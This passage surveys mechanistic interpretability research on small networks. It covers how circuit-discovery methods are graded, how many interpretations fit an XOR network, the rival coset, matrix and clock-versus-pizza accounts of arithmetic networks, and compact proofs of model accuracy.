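When the true circuit is known, researchers can grade methods that search for circuits. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC and four other methods on their models and scored each by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC did significantly better than three of the other methods and about as well as the fourth, which estimates the effects of edges from gradients at several points.

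A method could get a perfect score by finding the right connections without identifying what any node computes. On the two-unit networks, it could rank every edge correctly without distinguishing AND from OR. In these benchmarks, the researchers know what the nodes compute because they started from the program. The models are also small, and each contains only one algorithm. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

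Occasionally theory predicts the circuit that a network will learn through ordinary training. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that finds the shortest distance from a starting point to other points on a map. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeatedly updating each point's distance. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. Earlier work had shown that a network of this design must learn two steps of Bellman–Ford if training penalises unnecessary weights, and had predicted a circuit of 10 weights. *MINAR* recovered this circuit from 18,240 edges with several scoring methods, including ranking the edges by the size of their weights. One can read the algorithm from this circuit, but mainly because the designers built taking the minimum into the network and the theory explained what the remaining weights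 should do.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the program itself. They object that circuit discovery produces circuits, usually tied to inputs of a particular length and format, rather than programs. Their method reverses what Tracr does. It first rewrites a small trained transformer as a very long program in a variant of RASP, which is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be made linear. It then prunes the program and replaces learned operations with simple ones from a library, such as attending to positions that hold the same symbol. Huang and colleagues accept the result if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

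The method often produced short, readable programs for networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it didn't succeed for networks that failed on longer inputs. One program finds the most common symbol in a sequence by counting how often each symbol occurs. These programs come much closer to stating the algorithm than a list of edges does, because they give both the operations and their order. However, the method compares outputs to decide what to prune and replace, so a program that passes may still use different steps from the network.

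### Listing every explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 study by Méloux and three co-authors, examines how many explanations of one network pass the field's usual tests. The researchers trained small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks had two hidden layers of two to five neurons each.

They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they listed the subnetworks that connect the inputs to the output, ran each with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that always gave the full network's answer. They then tried to interpret each surviving circuit as a set of logic gates. They went through the layers in order and looked for ways to divide each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron acted as a gate on the neurons feeding it.

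The algorithm-first search began with formulas for the target gate, built from AND, OR and NOT. XOR has 56 such formulas with up to three levels of gates. For each formula, the researchers tried to assign its intermediate gates to sets of neurons, and kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

Neither search gave a unique answer. One XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer had 85 circuits with no errors, and these had 45,543 interpretations in total. Both formulas the researchers tested on this network passed, with 159 successful assignments between them. The numbers of interpretations and assignments grew quickly with network size. The median network with two neurons per layer had 38 interpretations and 8 assignments, and the median network with five had 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one assignment, and none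 had exactly one interpretation.

Sutter and colleagues' triviality theorem relied on alignment maps of unlimited complexity. The maps in this study only divide the activations of a few neurons into 0s and 1s, so ruling out complicated maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

The totals are hard to interpret as counts of rival theories. If a circuit still works with an unnecessary connection added, the search counts the larger circuit separately. However, the researchers left out interpretations that spread one gate over several neurons, and when comparing sizes, they counted only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network. XOR is also an unusually simple task, with only four distinct inputs apart from noise. When the researchers trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but not beyond that.

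The researchers found the same problem in a larger network that they trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 error-free circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also reports alternative groups of neurons in pretrained language models, and they occur more often when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

### One circuit with 24 interpretations

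*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* lists 24 interpretations of a circuit in a second XOR network. The circuit is small enough to work through by hand. Two neurons, n1 and n2, receive the inputs and feed two more, m1 and m2, which feed the output. In one interpretation, n1 computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and n2 computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Neuron m1 is 0 only when n1 is 1 and n2 is 0, and m2 computes n1 OR n2. The output is NOT m1.

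| Inputs | n1 | n2 | m1 | m2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Another interpretation is identical except that the output is m2 AND NOT m1. The two rules disagree only when m1 and m2 are both 0. No row of the table has those values, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish the rules, but an interchange intervention can. If a researcher runs the circuit on input 1, 1 and gives m1 its activation from input 0, 1, both neurons represent 0. The first rule then predicts an output of 1, and the second predicts 0.

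The interpretations also disagree about n1 and n2. In twelve of them, n1 is NAND and n2 is NOR, and in the other twelve the labels are swapped. Both labelings fit the published cut-offs. The activation of n1 is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, below −0.003 when both are 1, and in between when only one is 1. Splitting the activations at the lower cut-off makes n1 a NAND gate, and splitting them at the upper one makes it a NOR gate. The same is true of n2, with different cut-offs. Each neuron in effect records how many inputs are 1, but the search only allowed labels with two values.

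A researcher could test these labels with one more swap, by running the circuit on the input 0, 1 but giving n1 its activation from the input 0, 0. If n1 is NAND, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 1. If n1 is NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1, which makes n1 and n2 the same as on the input 0, 0, so the output should become 0. Either output would contradict twelve of the 24 interpretations.

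This circuit therefore has a definite response to every intervention, even though 24 interpretations fit its ordinary behaviour. The test was too weak to distinguish between them. More demanding tests would leave fewer interpretations, but might still leave more than one, since the algorithm-first search used interchange interventions and still accepted several formulas. That search tests each formula by swapping activations only in the neurons assigned to that formula's gates, so more than one formula can get a perfect score.

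### Which rivals are really different?

Some of the surviving formulas are the same algorithm in different notation. In the second XOR network, four of the 56 formulas passed. Two of them are

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)  
NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B)).

These two formulas are equivalent step by step under De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic. They also use the same neurons, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The researchers meant to exclude trivial variations such as negated gates, but this pair seems to be such a variation. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and both add an unnecessary second check that A or B is 1.

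*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, gives a general criterion under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The De Morgan pair meets it if the alignment map may swap 0 and 1. The rules "NOT m1" and "m2 AND NOT m1" don't meet it, because they give different outputs when m1 and m2 are both 0, so a network could implement one without implementing the other.

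The criterion needs a fixed level of detail. If an implementation only has to give the right final answer, all 56 formulas for XOR have the same implementations and so count as equivalent. If it has to match every weight, hardly any two descriptions count as equivalent.

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing networks. They make a variant of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether each network's activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other network's. If the two networks share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time. With two comparisons per round, n rounds and s cases in which the variant is at least as similar, the score is

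1 − |s/n − 1|.

It is 1 if the variant wins half the comparisons and 0 if it wins all of them.

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They used the training method from *InterpBench* to produce 100 networks for each program. Networks with the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score can therefore reflect broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

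On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. The method helps researchers judge whether an explanation of one network is likely to apply to another. But it doesn't identify the shared algorithm, and researchers need to know which parts lie outside the circuit before they can make the variants.

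Circuits with different edges can be equivalent or in conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable.

### Dropping uniqueness or adding criteria

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al.) leaves open whether an explanation has to be unique. One option is to accept several explanations as long as they help people predict or control the network, which is close to how Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions. This is reasonable if the explanations agree on everything a user cares about. But in the circuit with 24 interpretations, they disagree about the effects of interventions, so someone who wants to control the circuit still has a reason to find out which predictions are right.

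The other option is to add criteria, such as simplicity. But simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an otherwise different account. They think it more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a justification for any parts left out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do. Even this may not produce a unique answer. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

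*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes an example where interventions can settle which explanation is right but simplicity can't. Two pathways in a network each compute the answer, and the network outputs the OR of the two. Either pathway works alone, so there are two equally small, symmetric circuits and no reason to prefer one. On an input where both pathways give 0, changing either one to 1 changes the output, which shows that both belong in the explanation.

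The paper recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence does not rule out, rather than choosing one arbitrarily, and stating which further interventions could narrow the set. For the XOR circuit, that would mean publishing all 24 interpretations and the two swaps that could eliminate many of them.

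## Rival algorithms for the same small arithmetic networks

The 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit came from an exhaustive computer search, but people working by hand have also reached different explanations of the same kind of network. In 2023 and 2024, three groups studied small networks trained to combine permutations, and each published a different account of the algorithm. Their accounts differed even though all three groups could read every weight and run the networks on every possible input.

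### Networks that combine shuffles

A permutation of five items is like a shuffle of five cards in places 1 to 5. There are 120 such shuffles. Doing one and then another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network's task is to output that shuffle. The 120 permutations, with this way of combining them, form the symmetric group S₅. The order matters. Swapping the cards in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, moves card 1 to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

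The network receives a first shuffle x and a second shuffle y, and scores every possible answer z. Each hidden neuron i has a learned number lᵢ(x) for every first shuffle and a learned number rᵢ(y) for every second one. It adds the two numbers and applies ReLU, and an output weight uᵢ(z) determines how the result changes the score of each answer:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

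In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 of these networks on S₅. Each had 128 hidden neurons and was trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The networks first memorised the training pairs and became accurate on the others only much later, which researchers call grokking. A diagram of nodes and arrows would look the same for all these networks, so an account of the algorithm has to come from patterns in the numbers l, r and u.

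### Multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. The most obvious representation of S₅ uses 5 × 5 matrices. If a shuffle moves card 1 to place 3, the first row of its matrix has a 1 in the third column and 0s elsewhere. The other rows record the other cards in the same way.

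On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle. For each candidate z, it then multiplies this matrix by the inverse of z's matrix and takes the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. With the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of cards that z puts in the right place. It is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other, because a shuffle can't misplace only one card.

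The proposal concerns irreducible representations, which don't split into smaller ones. The 5 × 5 representation splits into a part that is the same for every shuffle and the standard representation, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The sign, another irreducible representation, assigns each shuffle a single number, which is 1 if the shuffle amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if odd.

Stander and colleagues summarise four pieces of evidence for this account. The networks' scores correlate with the traces, the input and output weights seem to work as a lookup table for the matrices, the hidden neurons seem to contain the matrix product, and ablations suggest that these components are responsible for the networks' performance. In one S₅ network, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda removed the terms that their account relies on, and the loss rose from about 10⁻⁷ to 20.86. When they kept only those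 terms, it fell to about 10⁻¹¹. These effects are large, even though the product's matrix accounted for only about 12% of the variance in that network's hidden layer.

### One neuron that checks where a card went

Stander and colleagues repeated the setup and noticed that most neurons' numbers took only a few distinct values, which depended on the coset of a subgroup that a shuffle belonged to. A subgroup is a set of shuffles in which combining any two gives another shuffle in the set, such as all the shuffles that leave card 1 in place 1. A subgroup divides all the shuffles into equal-sized sets called cosets. In this example there are five cosets of 24 shuffles each, one for each place card 1 can go. The shuffles can also be divided by which place supplies the card that ends up in place 5.

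The paper gives an idealised neuron that uses both divisions:

| Place | l, if the first shuffle moves card 1 to this place | r, if the second shuffle moves the card in this place to place 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 2, so l = 2. If the second shuffle moves the card in place 2 to place 5, then card 1 ends up in place 5, r = −2, and the sum is 0. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in place 4 to place 5, then a different card ends up there, r = 2, the sum is 4, and the neuron fires. In general, the sum is 0 exactly when card 1 ends up in place 5.

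ReLU makes the neuron less informative than the sum. Of the 25 combinations of l and r, five give 0, ten give a positive sum and ten give a negative one, which ReLU turns into 0. If the neuron fires, card 1 is certainly not in place 5. If it does not fire, the chance that card 1 is there is only one in three. Stander and colleagues say that other neurons make up for the lost information, such as one with all the signs reversed, which fires on the ten combinations with a negative sum. The answers to all 25 questions of the form "is card p in place q?" identify the shuffle. The networks also use other subgroups, and each network has at least two neurons for the sign.

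### Why removing neurons settled nothing

To check whether the networks rely on the coset neurons, Stander and colleagues compared each neuron with all 156 subgroups of S₅. They added up the variance of its values within the cosets and divided by the overall variance. A score near 0 means the neuron responds almost identically to shuffles in the same coset, and a score of 1 or more means the cosets don't help to describe its values. They then removed every neuron that scored 1 or more. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

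This ablation was mild. It removed only about one neuron in 128, because more than 99.2% of all the neurons examined scored below 1. Stricter cut-offs were more informative. At 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 neurons and the median accuracy was still 100%, though many networks failed. The neurons that fit the coset pattern most closely therefore seem to matter most.

But coset neurons are also the ones that matter if the network multiplies matrices. In the example, l(x) depends only on where card 1 goes, which the first row of x's matrix records. Multiplying that row by the column (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) gives l(x), so the neuron's number is a weighted sum of entries of a representation matrix, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found. Because the five values sum to zero, the part of the 5 × 5 representation that never changes drops out, leaving only the standard representation. An ablation that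 keeps coset neurons and one that keeps this representation preserve largely the same weights.

The correlation between the scores and the traces has the same problem. A network could count how many statements of the form "card p is in place q" hold for both z and the true answer. This count equals the trace of the 5 × 5 matrices, but the network can compute it without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces.

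They also argue that some evidence favours cosets. They found no sign of a lookup table or a matrix product, except for the one-number sign representation. Neurons that detected the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% between neurons for different but related subgroups, such as those that leave card 1 or card 2 in place, even though such neurons often belong to the same representation. This difference is hard to explain if the representation is the unit of computation. Removing neurons doesn't reveal it, because it concerns what the output layer does with each neuron.

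### Changing the activation function

Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways for which the coset account predicts specific results. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later made the same changes to networks trained to add modulo 53, where totals start again from 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and 0 alone, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The table gives mean accuracy and loss over 128 networks of each kind.

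| Change to the network | Shuffles (S₅) | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99%, 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55%, 0.0711 |
| exchange the left and right embeddings | 1%, 4.76 | 3.85%, 4.15 |
| reverse the sign of l only | 0%, 22.39 | 0%, 17.2 |
| reverse the signs of l and r | 100%, 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69%, 0.0663 |
| replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88%, 0.0045 |
| add noise with mean 1 | 88%, 0.029 | 49.8%, 1.79 |
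| add noise with mean −1 | 98%, 0.0021 | 83.17%, 0.780 |

The example neuron shows why the coset account predicts the results for shuffles. Reversing both signs still gives 0 when card 1 is in place 5. Reversing only l gives 0 in the wrong cases, such as when the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 4 to place 5. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value makes the neuron fire on negative sums too, so it becomes a perfect detector. Noise that raises the sums does more harm than noise that lowers them, because it makes neurons fire when they should not.

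Only some of these changes can distinguish cosets from matrix multiplication. Exchanging the embeddings should ruin almost any algorithm for S₅, because the order of the shuffles matters. The sign changes don't help either, because matrix multiplication predicts the same pattern: reversing the sign of one matrix reverses the sign of the product, and reversing both leaves it unchanged. The absolute-value result is the most useful. Replacing part of a network with something it never used in training would normally do damage, but here it cut the mean loss by a factor of about five million. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account doesn't predict this. That account also doesn't explain how ReLU would produce a matrix product.

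However, every change had an effect in the same direction on addition modulo 53. The absolute-value result therefore counts against an account that can't explain it, but doesn't show that cosets are the right alternative. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions like these can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one, which seems right for these tests. A more specific prediction, such as the exact score of each wrong answer after a change, might have distinguished more accounts.

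### How 25 neurons find one shuffle

Wu and colleagues also argue that the coset account is incomplete. Many choices of l and r add up to 0 in the right cases, and some would make a poor network. The account only loosely constrains the output weights and omits the bias. To fill these gaps, they studied how the neurons' numbers relate to one another in 100 networks trained on S₅.

Their account centres on a set of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. They call this a ρ-set, where ρ stands for the representation. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, which the matrices rearrange as the shuffles rearrange cards. Each circuit has a neuron, or several that act as one, for every pair of vectors in the set, so five vectors give 25 pairs, one for each card p and place q.

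The important discovery is that all 25 neurons use the same five numbers, a₁ to a₅. Suppose the first shuffle moves card p to place j, and the second fills place q from place i. The neuron for p and q then computes

ReLU(aⱼ − aᵢ),

and its output weight lowers the score of every answer that puts card p in place q. (This leaves out a constant that is the same for all answers.) The neuron in the coset example has this form, with p = 1, q = 5 and the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2, −4.

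We can now work out by hand why the network gets the right answer. Any candidate z puts each of the five cards in one place, so exactly five of the 25 neurons can lower its score. If z is correct, i equals j for every card, so all five differences are 0 and the score stays at 0. If z is wrong, some of the differences are not 0, provided that the five numbers are all different. The differences still add up to 0, because the i's and the j's each run through all five places once, so at least one difference must be positive. The neuron for that difference fires and lowers the score.

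For example, suppose z matches the correct answer except that it swaps the final places of the two cards that were in places 2 and 4 after the first shuffle. The differences for these cards are 2 − (−2) = 4 and −2 − 2 = −4. ReLU keeps the 4 and changes the −4 to 0, so z scores −4, which is less than the correct answer's score.

This explanation is compositional because the right answer follows from what each neuron computes and how the output layer combines the results. It also corrects the idea that each neuron needs a partner with reversed signs, because whenever one neuron misses a misplaced card, another in the complete set fires.

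The same argument explains the interventions. The five differences for any candidate add up to 0, so their positive and negative parts are equal in size. Reversing both signs exchanges the two parts and leaves the scores unchanged, which fits the loss staying at 1.97 × 10⁻⁶. Taking the absolute value counts both parts, which doubles the scores. When a network is confident and correct, doubling its scores roughly squares the loss. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², within a factor of about ten of the loss Stander and colleagues measured.

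Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's values fit the ρ-set pattern exactly when they are constant on cosets and come from a single irreducible representation. Neither property implies the other. For example, a neuron with the values 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 would be constant on cosets, but because the values don't add up to zero, it would mix the standard representation with a constant part. The two earlier groups had each described one of these properties of individual neurons, but not the relation between the neurons.

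The new account also explains a puzzling earlier result, that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are also 4 × 4. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. How often networks learn each representation of S₅ tracks the size of its smallest ρ-set, not the size of its matrices.

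Even so, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their 100 networks. In 45 of the 100, the neurons don't share the same numbers a, or some pairs are missing. They discovered this when they could not derive accuracy guarantees from the account for many networks. All 100 fit both earlier descriptions, but those descriptions explain less about each network.

### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that the networks learn at least two algorithms. Neel Nanda and colleagues had described one of them, the clock algorithm, earlier that year.

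Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The number a gets the angle θₐ = 2πka/59, where k is a whole number that sets the spacing, and the network stores the coordinates (cos θₐ, sin θₐ).

In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles. It can do this by multiplying coordinates, because

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b,

and there is a similar formula for the sine. It then scores each candidate c by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others.

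In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre towards 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The midpoint between 8 and 10, which also add up to 6, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, and the network works out which line the midpoint is on with the help of absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The score for c is

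|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the score of the right answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are, as these sums on a 12-hour clock show:

| Sum | Clock's score for 6 | Pizza's score for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 12 + 6 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on the last row because 12 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

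### Measuring which one a network uses

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to classify networks. They measured how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs the same distance apart, then divided that by how much it varies across all pairs. The ratio should be low for a pizza and high for a clock. It was 0.17 for a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform and 0.85 for one with ordinary, learned attention.

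Another test measures how similarly small changes to the two inputs' coordinates affect the scores. The effects should be the same in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the coordinates, but generally not in the clock algorithm, where the effect of changing one coordinate depends on the coordinates that multiply it. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the network with uniform attention scored 0.99 and the one with learned attention scored 0.33.

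The strongest evidence for the pizza algorithm comes from a test in which researchers reduced the network with uniform attention to a single circle. The pizza formula then explained over 99% of the variation in the scores of all possible answers, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Accuracy fell to zero for pairs at particular distances, as expected if the network uses the pizza algorithm. Removing circles is a kind of ablation, but the researchers learned which formula fits from the pattern of the remaining scores, not from the size of the loss.

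In "The Clock and the Pizza", networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention was gradually changed from uniform to learned. "The Clock and the Pizza" attributes the switch to attention's ability to multiply, which the clock algorithm needs. The classification covers only about a third of the paper's one-layer transformers, because the rest did not arrange the numbers in clear enough circles.

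### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the answer is the only number in that range that belongs to both cosets.

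The exact theorem requires a composite modulus, such as 91 = 7 × 13, but 59 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets. With modulus 66, a neuron of frequency 11 that computes cos(2π · 11a/66) has the same value at every multiple of 6, and these multiples form an exact coset. With the prime modulus 67, cos(2π · 11a/67) is 1 at 0, about 0.996 at 6 and about −0.999 at 3. The neuron still groups 0 with 6 and separates both from 3, but the grouping is no longer exact. Several neurons with different frequencies can together narrow the possibilities down to one answer.

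The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained, including clock and pizza networks, followed this pattern. With a modulus of 66, the networks also tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. Replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

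These results support the claim that the networks combine periodic information about the answer. The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is harder to test, because an approximate coset can be any run of neighbouring numbers once they are arranged by the neuron's frequency. The proof that neurons fire on such sets is short and, according to the paper, applies to any wave-like neuron. The evidence therefore comes from the number of frequencies, the preference for exact cosets and the good fit of the waves.

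### Is the clock really a pizza?

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers made the stronger claim, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the clock and pizza networks do not learn different circuits. If a network has already added the angles before its hidden layer, all pairs with the same sum should give that layer the same input, and the possible inputs should form a circle. The inputs should fill a disc if the network has only averaged the points.

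They downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the neurons for one of its frequencies. The inputs to these neurons formed a disc, as in the pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. The activations also depended on the distance between the two numbers, which was supposed to be a sign of a pizza network. This is direct evidence against the clock account of that step for these neurons.

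They then trained hundreds of networks and found that those with uniform and learned attention were very similar in this respect. The earlier measurements didn't always separate the two kinds either. Still, the two kinds differed significantly, in the statistical sense, on every measure, and the difference in how symmetrically the two inputs affect the scores was large. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also had a component that depends on the sum of the angles, as in the clock algorithm. The researchers say that attention in these networks acts as a nonlinear layer too weak to give every neuron such a component. A mixture, in which most of the hidden layer receives a pizza-like input and attention adds a little of the clock, fits these results better than two separate types.

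### Rivals or levels of description

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections. Programmers can implement breadth-first search with different data structures, and the resulting programs share the same algorithm at one level of description but differ at another. Whether two accounts of a neural network are related in this way depends on what each predicts about the network's internal values.

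The clock and the pizza are rivals because they give different accounts of the same intermediate value. Suppose a 12-hour network with one circle is computing 3 + 3, and a researcher replaces its attention layer's output with the one for 1 + 5. The clock account predicts no change, since both pairs add up to 6, while the pizza account predicts that the score for 6 will fall by half. The more abstract approximate Chinese remainder algorithm makes no prediction about this swap, so it is compatible with either account. It isn't equivalent to them by Sun and Toneva's criterion, because a pizza network implements the abstract algorithm without implementing the clock.

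The permutation dispute involves both kinds of disagreement. "Constant on cosets" and "built from one representation" are compatible descriptions of a neuron's weights, and the ρ-set account includes both. But the original matrix account also claimed that the hidden layer computes a matrix product as an intermediate step. A network that only performs the 25 comparisons of the ρ-set account doesn't take that step, even though its scores look as if it did.

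A more abstract description can resolve a disagreement without showing which of the detailed accounts was right. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, which would bring shuffles and modular addition under one description, but they had not tested the groups in between. Even if the conjecture is true, it wouldn't explain why 25 neurons are enough for S₅ or why a pizza network with a single circle performs worst on numbers on opposite sides of it, both of which the more detailed accounts predict.

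## Judging an explanation by the proof it makes possible

The proofs that exposed the gaps in Wu and colleagues' account rest on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to show that it is accurate without running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation, guarantees higher accuracy, or does both.

### A guarantee that survives a wrong explanation

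The researcher writes a program called a verifier. It takes a network's weights θ and an explanation π, and returns a number V that satisfies

V(θ, π) ≤ true accuracy of θ

for every possible network and explanation, including false explanations. The explanation can suggest a shortcut, but the verifier has to check against the weights that the shortcut is safe. An explanation that merely asserts 100% accuracy is therefore worthless.

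Two verifiers need no explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy but a vacuous one, meaning it gives no information about the network. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy, which takes the most computation. A compact proof guarantees an accuracy well above 0 with much less computation than running every input. A proof has to be judged on both its bound and the computation it needs, because brute force gets a perfect bound without any understanding.

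The proof consists of a general argument that the verifier never overstates accuracy and a record of running the verifier on one network. The record is usually much longer than the argument, so researchers measure a proof's length by the amount of computation needed to run the verifier.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a "pessimal ablation". A proof has to assign the unexplained parts of the network the values that would reduce accuracy most, rather than uninformative values.

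### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP. They averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On the list 50, 49, 20, 7, it gives 50 about 77% of its attention, so 50 gets the highest score. The researchers turned this account into 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of it. The table shows some of them, with the compute each one needs rounded to a power of two.

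| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. For the list 50, 20, 7, 31, a wrong answer's score minus the score for 50 is a sum with one term for each number in the list, apart from a positive factor and some small effects of position. This sum is halfway between the sums for 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31, so a wrong answer that scores below 50 on both of those lists also scores below it on the original. This shortcut reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million. The guarantee is weaker because the verifier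 counts a list as a failure whenever one of the simpler lists fails, even if the network gets the original right.

The third strategy relies on attention rising steadily with the size of a number. The verifier can then handle all numbers well below the largest together, by assuming that the most harmful of them is present.

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two parts of a score depend on the same number y. The first contributes 5 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, and the second does the reverse. Their total is always 5, but a verifier that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0, because it uses a different y for each. If the researcher knows that the second part depends on almost nothing except y, the verifier can add that part's average for each y to the first part before taking the worst case, which recovers the 5. A change of this kind doubled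 the guarantee, so a bound partly measures the researcher's skill at turning an explanation into a proof.

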